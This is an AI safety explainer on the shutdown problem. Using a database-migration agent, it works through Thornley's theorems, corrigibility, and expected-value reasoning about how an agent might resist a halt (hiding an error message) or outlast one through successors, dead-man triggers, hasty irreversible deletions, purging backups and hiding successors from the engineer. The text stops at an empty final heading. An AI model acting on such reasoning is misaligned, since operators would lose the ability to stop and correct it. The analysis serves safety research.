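# Why a goal-directed AI agent may arrange effects that outlast its own shutdown

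## The shutdown problem and what an order to stop does not reach

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, with little human direction. Its operators need to be able to stop it, because the task may turn out to be a mistake or the agent may be doing it badly. In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to design an agent that stops when its operators tell it to, leaves them free to give or withhold that order, and otherwise does useful work. Much of the literature concerns agents that might resist the order. But an agent can obey the order fully and still affect the world after it stops, through what it did or started while it was running.

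### A coding agent and its harness

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to migrate its customer database from an old server to a new one. The agent has to copy the records, check that the copies match the originals, redirect the company's applications to the new server, and then delete the old data. The job runs for many hours, and an engineer may call it off at any moment.

This agent is built around a language model, which on its own only writes text. The program around the model, called the harness, does everything else. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, sends back the results and repeats the cycle until the work is done. If the model replies with a request to copy a table (a "tool call"), the harness runs the copy command. A model connected to software in this way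 is a tool-using agent. It may be able to run commands, send messages or start a second agent, which Joshi calls a helper.

The harness also contains the engineer's Stop button. For a true stop, Joshi requires at least that the harness start no new tool run and send no new request to the model afterward. The halt, or shutdown, is the point at which the agent's own run ends on an operator's order. A command that the harness has already launched, however, is an ordinary program on one of the company's machines, and it may not need the model to keep running.

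### Goals and utility functions

Theoretical work on shutdown deals with goal-directed agents, meaning systems whose choices we can predict well by assuming that they select actions for their expected contribution to some goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on this idea. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. If the mouse always walks to the cheese, assuming that it wants the cheese predicts its moves much better than random guessing does, and the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that walks towards the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero.

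*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises technical and conceptual problems with this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, it is harder to say whether a particular language-model agent falls under the theory. Even so, the arguments about goal-directed agents apply to an agent to the extent that "it is trying to complete the migration" predicts what it does when something gets in its way.

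Theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each available action by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability under that action and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest score. For the migration agent, a complete and verified migration might be worth 10 and a half-finished one 2. These numbers summarise a pattern of choices, and nobody types them into a language model. Words like "prefers" and "wants" below also summarise patterns of choices.

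### What the shutdown problem asks for

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the shutdown problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They also require that it not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage, and that it preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down even as the system changes or creates new parts. Nayebi (2026) says part of corrigibility's appeal is that it is a more neutral target than a specification of everything humans value.

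Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. The migration agent has this reason even without a fear of death, because stopping halfway leaves it with an outcome worth 2 instead of a possible 10.

An obvious remedy is to give the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Soares and colleagues tested this idea in a three-step model: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If the reward for stopping is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make the press less likely. If it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to make the press more likely, and might do something harmful just to alarm its programmers into pressing. Soares and colleagues therefore asked for a utility function that makes the agent shut down on command, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the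 command, and otherwise leaves it to pursue its normal goal. They also required that any subagents or successors obey shutdown commands. They knew of no solution that met all these conditions.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works with a narrower version. He wants an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
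3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

The third requirement is needed because a program that does nothing satisfies the other two. Thornley says explicitly that his notion, shutdownability, is narrower than corrigibility. It doesn't require an agent to repair the shutdown button, accept modifications, or make sure its subagents do all this too. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a shutdown, arguing that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

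### Thornley's first theorem

In plain words, Thornley's first theorem is that agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to get it pressed.

The setting is a moment at which the agent has three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Take the migration agent at the halfway point, and suppose it puts the chance of a press at 50 per cent if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. If it can cut the chance to 10 per cent, say by hiding an error message that would worry the engineer, the figure rises to 9.2. If it raises the chance to 90 per cent, the figure falls to 2.8. So it hides the message. (The numbers are only an illustration; the theorem needs no utility function, just a ranking.)

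The proof depends on six conditions, most of them modest. The agent's ranking of two prospects does not depend on what other options are available. Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome, and it does not mind how probability is split between prospects it regards as equally good. It cares about the consequences of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

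An obvious objection to this last condition is that we could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley replies that a powerful agent has too many ways to tamper. Training might teach it not to block the engineer's hand but leave it willing to mislead her or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when an unusually good opportunity comes along. Thorstad is less convinced that the theorem bears on real danger. He distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once somebody has made a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A well-trained agent might treat an order to stop in the same way. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether training can produce a response to orders that is general and strong enough, and the theorem cannot settle that.

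One could also hope for an agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is hard to achieve. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of prospects, and does so consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these 36 pairings. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, and so has a reason to interfere.

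Some researchers have also taken up the less intuitive half of the first theorem, about agents that prefer that the shutdown button be pressed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown, and defend this proposal against the worry that such agents would manipulate people into switching them off. Experimenters have concentrated on the other half. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a stop request into recorded agent runs to test whether the agent complies.

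### Resisting a halt and outlasting one

People usually picture a stop as something like the red button beside an escalator, the simplest case that Perez (2026) considers in *The Law of Stop*. Pressing the button removes the hazard because the hazard is the moving steps. Legislators have applied the same idea to AI. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, though Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. He argues that stopping a software agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

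In the migration example, the agent schedules a job on the old server at three in the afternoon to delete the customer data at midnight. At six the engineer presses Stop. The agent doesn't try to delay or dissuade her, and the harness ends the run, but the server still deletes the data at midnight.

An agent's actions can have effects after it is shut down even if it never resisted the shutdown. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that before the halt, an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a future action, or launched a program that runs independently. Saved instructions and changed settings can also affect other programs later. Sometimes the cause is ordinary engineering. In the agent frameworks examined in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), cancelling a run could leave its tools working in the background. Lu also points out that if the agent has already altered another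 organisation's system or sent information out, shutting everything down will not necessarily undo it.

Thornley's first theorem does not cover this case because his decision tree ends when the button is pressed and the agent shuts down. The agent's three options can change only the chance of a press, not what follows one. This simplification is reasonable for studying interference with a button, but it leaves out an agent's ability to influence what happens after shutdown, which the migration agent used.

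Suppose that before the halt the agent arranges for the remaining steps to run without it, so that the migration gets finished either way. Suppose also that its goal counts work completed after it has stopped, though many goals do not. The outcome is then worth 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere with the button. It meets all three of Thornley's requirements, but if the engineer wanted to stop the migration, her order is now nearly pointless.

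An agent that would rather avoid a halt might resist it, by making it less likely, later or less complete. Or it might outlast the halt, by shaping what happens afterwards without interfering with the order. The distinction is less clear when the agent starts a full copy of itself on another server. Thornley counts copying among the ways to avoid shutdown, and an engineer who meant "stop this agent everywhere" would surely agree.

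Soares and colleagues had already recognized that checking whether the original machine has stopped is too weak a test of shutdown. In their more general model, the score for a proper shutdown has to depend on what the agent did before the order, including whether it built a successor that nobody can shut down. They also admitted that they could not say exactly what "shut down" should mean for an agent with projects under way. An agent putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of the heavy machinery at once, but taking down what it had built would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days.

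### Three forms of lasting effect

A lasting effect is any change or activity that the agent causes and that continues after the halt, whether or not anyone intended it. Three forms matter most when an agent has a reason to plan for a halt. In front-loading, the agent acts earlier because it expects a halt. For example, it deletes the old data this afternoon, before it has finished checking the copies. A successor is another agent, a copy of the first, or an automated process that carries on the work, such as a helper agent that keeps transferring records or the midnight job in the scheduler. A dead-man trigger acts because the agent has stopped. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent.

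| Form | When the agent acts | When the effect occurs | Does it depend on the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loading | Before the halt, and sooner than it otherwise would | Straight away, usually while the agent is still running | Only through expectation: the agent hurries because it foresees a halt, but the effect occurs even if none comes |
| Successor | Before the halt | For as long as the successor runs, including after the halt | No: the work carries on whether or not the agent stops |
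| Dead-man trigger | Before the halt | After the halt | Yes: the agent's silence sets it off |

In every row, the agent has finished its part before the order to stop arrives, so how readily it complies doesn't show what it has left behind.

Persistence alone is not a sign of misconduct either. The company ordered a migration so that its data would remain on the new server after the agent had gone. It may also want a backup job that runs every night with no agent present. It may even want something built like a dead-man trigger, such as a standby server that takes over when the main one stops sending its signal. This is a common safeguard against failure. For a service that must keep operating, Lu advises having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

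Whether a lasting effect is acceptable depends on whether the people in charge asked for it or would have agreed to it, and on whether the prospect of a halt changed what the agent did. If the engineer told the agent to delete the old data as soon as the copies passed their checks, a deletion at four in the afternoon is routine. If the agent skipped the checks because it had read a message saying she meant to stop it at five, it was front-loading, even though the server's log holds the same command in both cases.

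## When a goal gives reasons that extend past shutdown

While both are running, an agent that earns a point for every record it copies will behave much like an agent whose goal is to get the whole database onto the new server. The first agent gains nothing from copying that happens after it stops, but for the second, that copying may be as good as copying the records itself.

### Value before and after the halt

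Suppose the agent is considering some action *a*. Its expected value for that action splits into two parts:

V(a) = B(a) + A(a)

B(a) is the value the agent expects before shutdown, and A(a) is the value it expects from the world after shutdown, measured by the same goal. Both are averages over things the agent does not know, such as when shutdown will come and what people will do afterwards.

For the agent that earns points, all the value is in B. For an agent whose goal is to have the database in order next Monday, B is zero, because nothing that happens during the copying has value in itself. If the halt comes before Monday, all the value is in A.

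An agent has a reason to leave lasting effects only if its goal depends on what happens after it shuts down and its present actions can change what happens then. An agent that earns points only while it is running could schedule a job to run after the shutdown, but it would gain nothing by doing so. An agent whose goal concerns what happens on Monday would also lack a reason if it ran in a sealed test machine that an engineer wipes after each run, because nothing it did there would last until Monday.

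Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a way to picture A. He models an agent as choosing among lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. A running agent can usually reach many lotteries, depending on what it does next, but a destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it is left with one. Tarsney uses the model to study why agents might seek power, which he understands as access to a wider range of lotteries. But an agent can also influence beforehand which lottery it will be left with, for example by scheduling a job. A(a) is the expected utility of that lottery.

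The agent's incentive to delay a halt is then the difference in value, to the agent, between the best lottery it could reach by continuing to run and the lottery it would face if halted. It can avoid losing that value by avoiding the halt, or lose less by improving the lottery it would face afterward.

### Four objectives compared

| Objective | Incentive to delay the halt | Incentive to leave effects |
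|---|---|---|
| The sum of rewards up to the halt | Yes if the agent expects positive rewards; the reverse if it expects negative ones | None, because nothing after the halt adds to the sum |
| The state of the world at a later date | Usually yes, because a running agent can still correct that state | Yes, because all the value lies after the halt if the halt comes before the date |
| Completion of a task | Yes until the task is complete, none afterwards | Yes if completion by other means counts; none if the agent must do the work itself |
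| Following the operator's current instructions | None, provided that obeying an order to stop counts as much as obeying any other | None beyond what the instructions ask for |

An agent with the Monday goal may want to leave something in place to protect the data even after the migration is complete, because someone could change the data back before Monday. An agent that only has to complete the migration has no reason to do this once the work is done.

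The last row depends on what "current" means. Suppose an agent is told at three o'clock to finish a migration and expects an order to stop at five. If its objective is to follow whatever instruction is in force at each moment, it has a reason not to schedule a job that would still be copying at six, because that would violate the stop order. If its objective is to carry out the instruction it has at three, it has all the reasons of an agent with a completion goal, including a reason to prepare for the stop order. The two agents may look exactly alike until someone is about to stop them.

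Nobody can tell by inspecting a language model which of these objectives best predicts its behaviour, and a mixture may predict it better than any single one. An agent whose rewards stop at shutdown can also have a reason to hurry, even though it has no interest in what happens afterwards.

### When reward ends with the agent

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out how a reward-maximising agent behaves when its reward stops at its death. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly, and a variant that knows its environment from the start. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward, together called a percept.

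The probabilities that such an agent assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, there is a 5 per cent chance that no percept arrives, and without a percept the agent cannot act again. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The 0 follows from rewards stopping at death, so nobody has to write it into the agent.

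Because death is worth 0, whether the agent avoids it depends on the sign of its other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that when rewards are non-negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as it has a better option. When rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. For example, if the agent expects three more rewards of 0.6 each, living is worth 1.8 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If every reward is reduced by 1, living is worth −1.2 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

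Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it does here because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. If the designers add an explicit death state and lower its reward by the same amount, the reversal disappears.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes competent enough to do so. They warn that a suicidal agent would pose a safety risk of its own. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut itself down instead of working.

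The agent has no reason to leave lasting effects in either version. The reward for death, A, is the same whatever state the world is in, so the agent's earlier work cannot improve it. The model shows how an agent may resist or seek shutdown without caring what happens afterwards. Martin and colleagues caution that the agents people build may behave differently from these idealised ones.

### Resisting and outlasting as substitutes

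An agent that wants a task completed, by whatever means, can protect it against a halt by resisting the halt or by building a successor. As an invented example, suppose a finished task is worth 100 to the agent, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and the chance of a halt before the task is finished is 0.9. Resisting subtracts 20 from the agent's payoff and lowers the chance of a halt to 0.3. Building a successor subtracts 10, and if the halt comes, the successor does work worth 60.

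| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Resist the halt | 0.7 × 100 − 20 | 50 |
| Build a successor | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 − 10 | 54 |
| Do both | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 − 30 | 58 |

This agent both resists shutdown and builds a successor. If its developers train away the resistance completely and change nothing else, the remaining options are worth 10 and 54, so the agent builds a successor and waits to be shut down. The training lowers the value of its best option by only 4 points. The operators can now stop the agent whenever they like, but its successor will continue the work.

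Removing the resistance also makes the successor more valuable. A successor adds a net 8 points for an agent that resists, because it will probably never be needed, and a net 44 for an agent that cannot resist. If building the successor subtracted 20 points instead of 10, the original agent would resist and build no successor, since resisting alone would be worth 50 and doing both only 48. After the training, its best option would be to build a successor, for a total of 44, so the training would produce a behaviour that the agent did not show before.

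The substitution can also run the other way, with a successor replacing resistance to shutdown. If the successor's work is worth 70 instead of 60, and the original deduction of 10 still applies, a successor alone is worth 63, while a successor combined with resistance is worth 61. The agent then leaves the stop button alone without being trained to, and a test for resistance doesn't detect a problem.

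Gunter and colleagues argue that an agent that does not resist shutdown could do only limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed the problem. That is reasonable if the harm stops when the agent does, but here the harm would continue. They also reason that such an agent will not deceive people to avoid shutdown. But an agent with a successor has a different motive to hide what it has done, because the engineer would stop the successor too if she knew about it.

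Gunter and colleagues' model can account for the problem. It represents shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave, and people using the model can choose to count a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents. Gunter and colleagues concede that subagents may be hard to quantify in practice.

The agent also has to expect the halt. With the original numbers, and if the agent can't resist, a successor is worth building only when the chance of a halt is above one in six. AIXI's estimate of that chance would eventually fall below any such threshold. Martin and colleagues show that its estimated chance of dying, on the path it actually follows, shrinks towards zero even in a dangerous environment, because it counts every step it survives as evidence of safety and can never observe its own death. A tool-using agent can learn about a halt in other ways,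 such as by reading a message that the engineer plans to stop it at five.

### Would almost any goal do?

The worked example assumed a particular goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* traces a well-known, more general argument to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to this argument, some means are useful for so many different ends that we can expect intelligent agents to pursue them even when we know nothing about what they ultimately want. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own intelligence, and acquiring better technology and more resources. On this view, resisting shutdown is a special case of self-preservation.

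The usual illustration of why an agent would avoid shutdown is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. But the robot could send someone else for the coffee before it is shut down. Survival is useful to such an agent because it keeps something working toward the goal, and a successor can do that too. So if the argument for self-preservation is sound, many agents also have a reason to build successors.

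Gallow argues that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. To test the thesis, he imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. When this agent faces a one-off choice between two acts, neither is more likely to be the rational one.

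With more options, or several choices in a row, he does find that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation. For example, suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most possible plans begin by playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

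Tarsney, who also assigns goals at random, gives the thesis more support. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, even at some sacrifice or risk. Survival meets the first condition if a surviving agent can always do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died. Tarsney thinks survival typically meets the second condition too.

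Tarsney admits that this takes some idealisation, and he and Gallow differ here. In the decisions that Gallow considers realistic, the agent may care about which act it chose, so no outcome in which it survives is exactly the same as one in which it dies. Tarsney's assumption holds for the migration agent if its goal depends only on the database, because a halted agent and an idle one then leave the same outcome.

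Even then, his result has limits. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance at the few good ones, so the two may choose differently. He expects convergence to be most predictive for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, and perhaps to predict rather little for agents with many competitors.

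Applied to lasting effects, these results favour the ability to choose an arrangement rather than any particular arrangement. An agent that can shape the lottery it leaves behind has more lotteries available than one that cannot. A particular arrangement, such as a scheduled copying job, replaces one final lottery with another, and a random goal may favour either.

Gallow's bias towards leaving less to chance also favours a script that reliably finishes the copying over a half-finished database that the engineer may or may not deal with. This bias can be slight, as in Gallow's illustration with three options, where the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow has also said that for power-seeking plans it conflicts with another bias, towards having more choices, and that he has no idea which is stronger. The two biases conflict less over a simple script,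 because it makes the result more predictable and gives the agent no new choices.

An agent is biased towards preserving its desires because, if it keeps them, it can later choose whichever of two prizes it likes better. If it changes them, it will get a prize chosen according to its new desires. When the agent's liking for each possible outcome is drawn from the same random distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two times in three. Similar reasoning seems to favour a successor that shares the agent's goal over one with a different goal, although Gallow does not draw that conclusion.

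Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that schedules a job can accept this, because it is acting on its current goal and the job will run even if the agent later changes or loses that goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Such an account may be hard to give for goals in general, but for the migration it seems enough that the job makes completion more likely.

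### Agents with more than one goal

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent with many goals will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with one of them. This objection applies even when we know the agent's task. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he applies the same reasoning to shutdown and notes that respect for human preferences might outweigh self-preservation.

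Thorstad is also unconvinced by theorems that count possible rewards. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that acts leading to more options are optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as acts leading to fewer, which makes shutdown look unattractive. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, agents would now tend to enter Dreamland and stay there. If they would, the danger is easy to fix, but if they would recognize the trick, we learn little about what agents want from counting options. The original model also has a more obvious defect when applied to lasting effects, because its single shutdown state cannot represent the difference between halting with a finished database and halting with a ruined one.

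Someone who worries about lasting effects can grant most of this. The company assigned the migration agent its goal, so the case for a successor doesn't depend on what most possible goals would favour. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree, and he accepts that people pursue money in ordinary ways, such as by working for a salary. Scheduling a job to finish an assigned task is much closer to earning a salary than to robbing a bank, so scruples strong enough to rule out a catastrophe may not stop an agent from scheduling the job.

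His objection still has force, and the worked example gives some idea of how much. For an agent that does not resist shutdown, building a successor is worth 44 points more than doing nothing, on a scale where the finished task is worth 100. The agent will therefore leave the successor unbuilt only if some other concern outweighs those 44 points. We cannot tell from theory whether a trained agent has a concern that strong. The concern also has to count against building the successor. An agent that cares only about obeying orders when they come, like Thorstad's dog, can build one without disobeying, because nobody has yet told it to stop.

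Thorstad could give a better reply, based on his argument that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. An agent that expects such a request could draw part of that conclusion in advance. The successor's work is worth 60 only if it will still be worth doing after the engineer has called it off. If she calls it off because the new server is corrupting records, finishing the migration may do more harm than good. In the example, the successor stops being worthwhile once the agent values its work at less than about 11. An agent that wants what the engineer wants might well lower its estimate that far, but one that wants only to have every record on the new server has no reason to lower it unless the engineer is worried that the records are not getting there.

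## Hurrying irreversible actions before an expected halt

Instead of preparing a successor, an agent that expects a halt can front-load the decisive steps of its work.

Deleting the old data is the decisive step in the migration. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the agent once the new server holds a sound database and the old copy is gone, and nothing until then. The careful plan is to run ten rounds of checks, repair any errors they find, and then delete the old data. The hasty plan is to delete it immediately. If the new database has an even chance of already being sound, the hasty plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50.

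### The hazard rate at which haste wins

If nobody is going to interrupt it, the agent prefers the careful plan. Now let h be the hazard rate, the probability that the engineer stops the agent at the next step, given that she hasn't done so yet. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − h, through two with probability (1 − h)^2, and through n with probability (1 − h)^n. A careful plan that takes n steps and yields V at the end is therefore worth (1 − h)^n × V. A hasty action that yields v at once doesn't run this risk, so the agent prefers it when

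v > (1 − h)^n × V

For the migration, V is 100, n is 10 and v is 50. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent the careful plan is worth 59.9, and the agent keeps checking. At 10 per cent it is worth 34.9, and the agent deletes. The switch comes where (1 − h)^10 equals one half, which is at about 6.7 per cent per step. The general formula for the threshold is 1 − (v/V)^(1/n), and it gives these hazard rates when the careful plan yields 100:

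| Value of the hasty action | Careful plan of 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.5% | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 12.9% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Shutdown risk affects the agent's choices most on long jobs. With a hundred steps to go, a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step is enough to make the agent take half the value now instead of waiting for all of it. A constant hazard rate has the same effect on its choices as impatience, even if the agent would wait for a larger payoff that was certain to come.

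The threshold also depends on what an interrupted job is worth. If a colleague could take over a half-checked migration, so that the agent values it at 20 instead of nothing, the threshold rises from 6.7 to 9.3 per cent. Having a successor also raises the threshold, and if the successor's work is worth 60, as in the earlier example, the agent never gains by hurrying.

A real agent could usually choose any number of rounds of checks from none to ten. Suppose that each round adds 5 to the value of the deletion, so that after k rounds it is worth 50 + 5k. Another round is then worthwhile if the hazard rate is below 1/(11 + k). The agent runs all ten rounds if the rate is below 5 per cent, four if it is 6.7 per cent, and none if it is above about 9 per cent. An engineer watching this agent would see the number of checks fall gradually as the risk of a halt grew.

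An agent that earns points only while it is running will hurry too, if the deletion earns its points immediately.

### When the engineer can undo the action

Many actions that agents take are hard to reverse. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) list deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message and completing a payment, and point out that taking such a step early in a job limits what can be corrected later. They are concerned with the harm to people relying on the agent, but irreversibility can also be an advantage to an agent that expects a halt.

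Suppose the old server keeps deleted data for a week, so the engineer can restore it. While the agent is running, it can delete the data again if she does. After the halt it can't, and its result lasts only if she leaves it alone or has no way to reverse it. Let q be the probability that she restores the data after the halt, and suppose the agent counts a restored database as a failure. A reversible deletion is then worth (1 − q)v. A permanent one is worth v − c, where c is the extra cost of making it permanent, such as the time it takes to purge the backups. The agent prefers haste when the better of the two beats the careful plan:

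max{(1 − q)v, v − c} > (1 − h)^n × V

(To keep the formula short, assume that the engineer would leave a careful migration in place.)

With q at 0.4, a reversible deletion is worth 30 and a permanent one 50 before deductions, so the agent will sacrifice up to 20 to make the deletion permanent. If it can't do that, its threshold for haste rises from 6.7 to 11.3 per cent. If it can purge the backups by sacrificing 10, the threshold is 8.8 per cent. Backups therefore weaken the incentive to hurry, but they also give an agent that can reach them a reason to destroy them.

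The agent values permanence only because it expects the engineer to undo something it wants. Suppose instead that she restores the old data only when the copies turn out to be bad, and that the agent values the restored database at 20. A reversible deletion is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, compared with 50 for a permanent one. An agent that wants what the engineer wants has good reason to leave her able to correct its mistakes, especially when it will be shut down before it can correct them itself.

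The agent that earns points only while running has no reason to prevent the data from being restored after the halt, because restoring it doesn't take back points the agent has already earned. So hurrying doesn't show that an agent has a goal extending past its shutdown. Using extra resources to make an effect permanent would be much better evidence of such a goal.

An operator can also block hasty actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that the harness block an action until its preconditions hold, for example until someone has approved a deletion. In their preliminary evaluation, with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, this blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. It also reduced usefulness somewhat, with usability at 75 to 92 per cent in scenarios where the action was authorised.

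### Thornley's third theorem

So far the agent has taken the risk of a halt as given, but Thornley's third theorem is about agents that can change it. His first theorem assumed that the agent gives up nothing else by interfering with the shutdown button. In practice, interference takes time and computing power that the agent could use for its task. The third theorem gives reason to doubt that this would deter patient agents, meaning agents that will accept less now for more later.

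In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, a modest requirement for a useful agent. Its shutdown button will be pressed at the second step unless it spends the first step preventing that. If it works normally, it discovers 50 facts and shuts down. If it prevents the press, it discovers nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second. It cares only about discovering facts, so it gives up the first 50 to stay running.

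The general proof compares two histories that begin identically, one in which the agent carries on and one in which it shuts down. If the agent prefers to carry on, its patience means there is a third history it likes even better, with an early loss and a larger gain after the point of shutdown. It must then prefer this third history to shutting down, so it will accept the early loss to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers to shut down, a mirror-image argument shows that it will accept an early loss to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The proof assumes that the agent can rank every pair of histories and does so consistently.

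A more patient agent will accept a larger early loss for the same later gain. Thornley adds that a patient agent may even be willing to overcome a trained aversion to tampering for the sake of a later gain.

A front-loading agent accepts the halt and collects its results early, whereas the agent in the theorem gives up early results to affect whether it is halted. The same agent may do either. If the fact-finding agent can't affect the button, it discovers its 50 facts at the first step, because there won't be a second step. Like an agent that relies on a successor, a front-loading agent can meet all three of Thornley's requirements.

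Thornley sees some promise in training agents to be impatient, although he warns that impatience makes them less useful. It would also make them hastier. If the migration agent discounts later results by 5 per cent per step, it starts deleting the data without checking at a hazard rate of 1.8 per cent instead of 6.7 per cent. Operators who use impatience to discourage tampering may therefore make agents more likely to rush irreversible actions.

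### A risk, a deadline and a shrinking budget

The hazard rate describes the case where an agent knows only that somebody could stop it at any time. If the engineer instead announces a time, and the halt comes before the careful plan's last step, the careful plan yields nothing and the agent does better by taking the hasty action, however little that yields. If the halt comes after the last step, the agent has no reason to hurry.

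When the agent can choose how many checks to run, it may hurry less if it knows when the halt will come than if the halt could come at any step. Suppose the engineer says that there is time for six more rounds of checks and the deletion. The agent runs all six rounds, and the deletion is worth 80. If it instead faces a constant one-in-six chance of being halted at each step, the halt still comes at the sixth step on average, but the agent deletes immediately, for a value of 50. Telling an agent truthfully when it will be halted can therefore keep it from skipping checks. But it also tells an agent inclined to resist the halt, or to set up a successor, how long it has.

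A budget differs from both because the agent uses it up by working. Operators often cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) or tool calls in a run. Each round of checks brings the halt closer, but the agent can delay it by writing less or combining several checks in one call. Unlike a stop order, an empty budget is not evidence that something is wrong with the migration.

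An agent has to keep track of its budget to respond to it, and current agents do this unevenly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict at each step a range for how much more of their budget they would need, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Across five frontier agents and four environments, stronger agents were not reliably better at this, with a correlation of only about 0.35 between general strength and budget awareness.

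In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling (2025)*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly adapted to the size of its budget. It made an average of 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100. The paper attributes this to a rigid strategy that ignores the remaining resources. But the agent used, on average, less than half of even the smaller budget, so the comparison doesn't show what it would do when a budget was about to run out.

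### Evidence from language models under pressure

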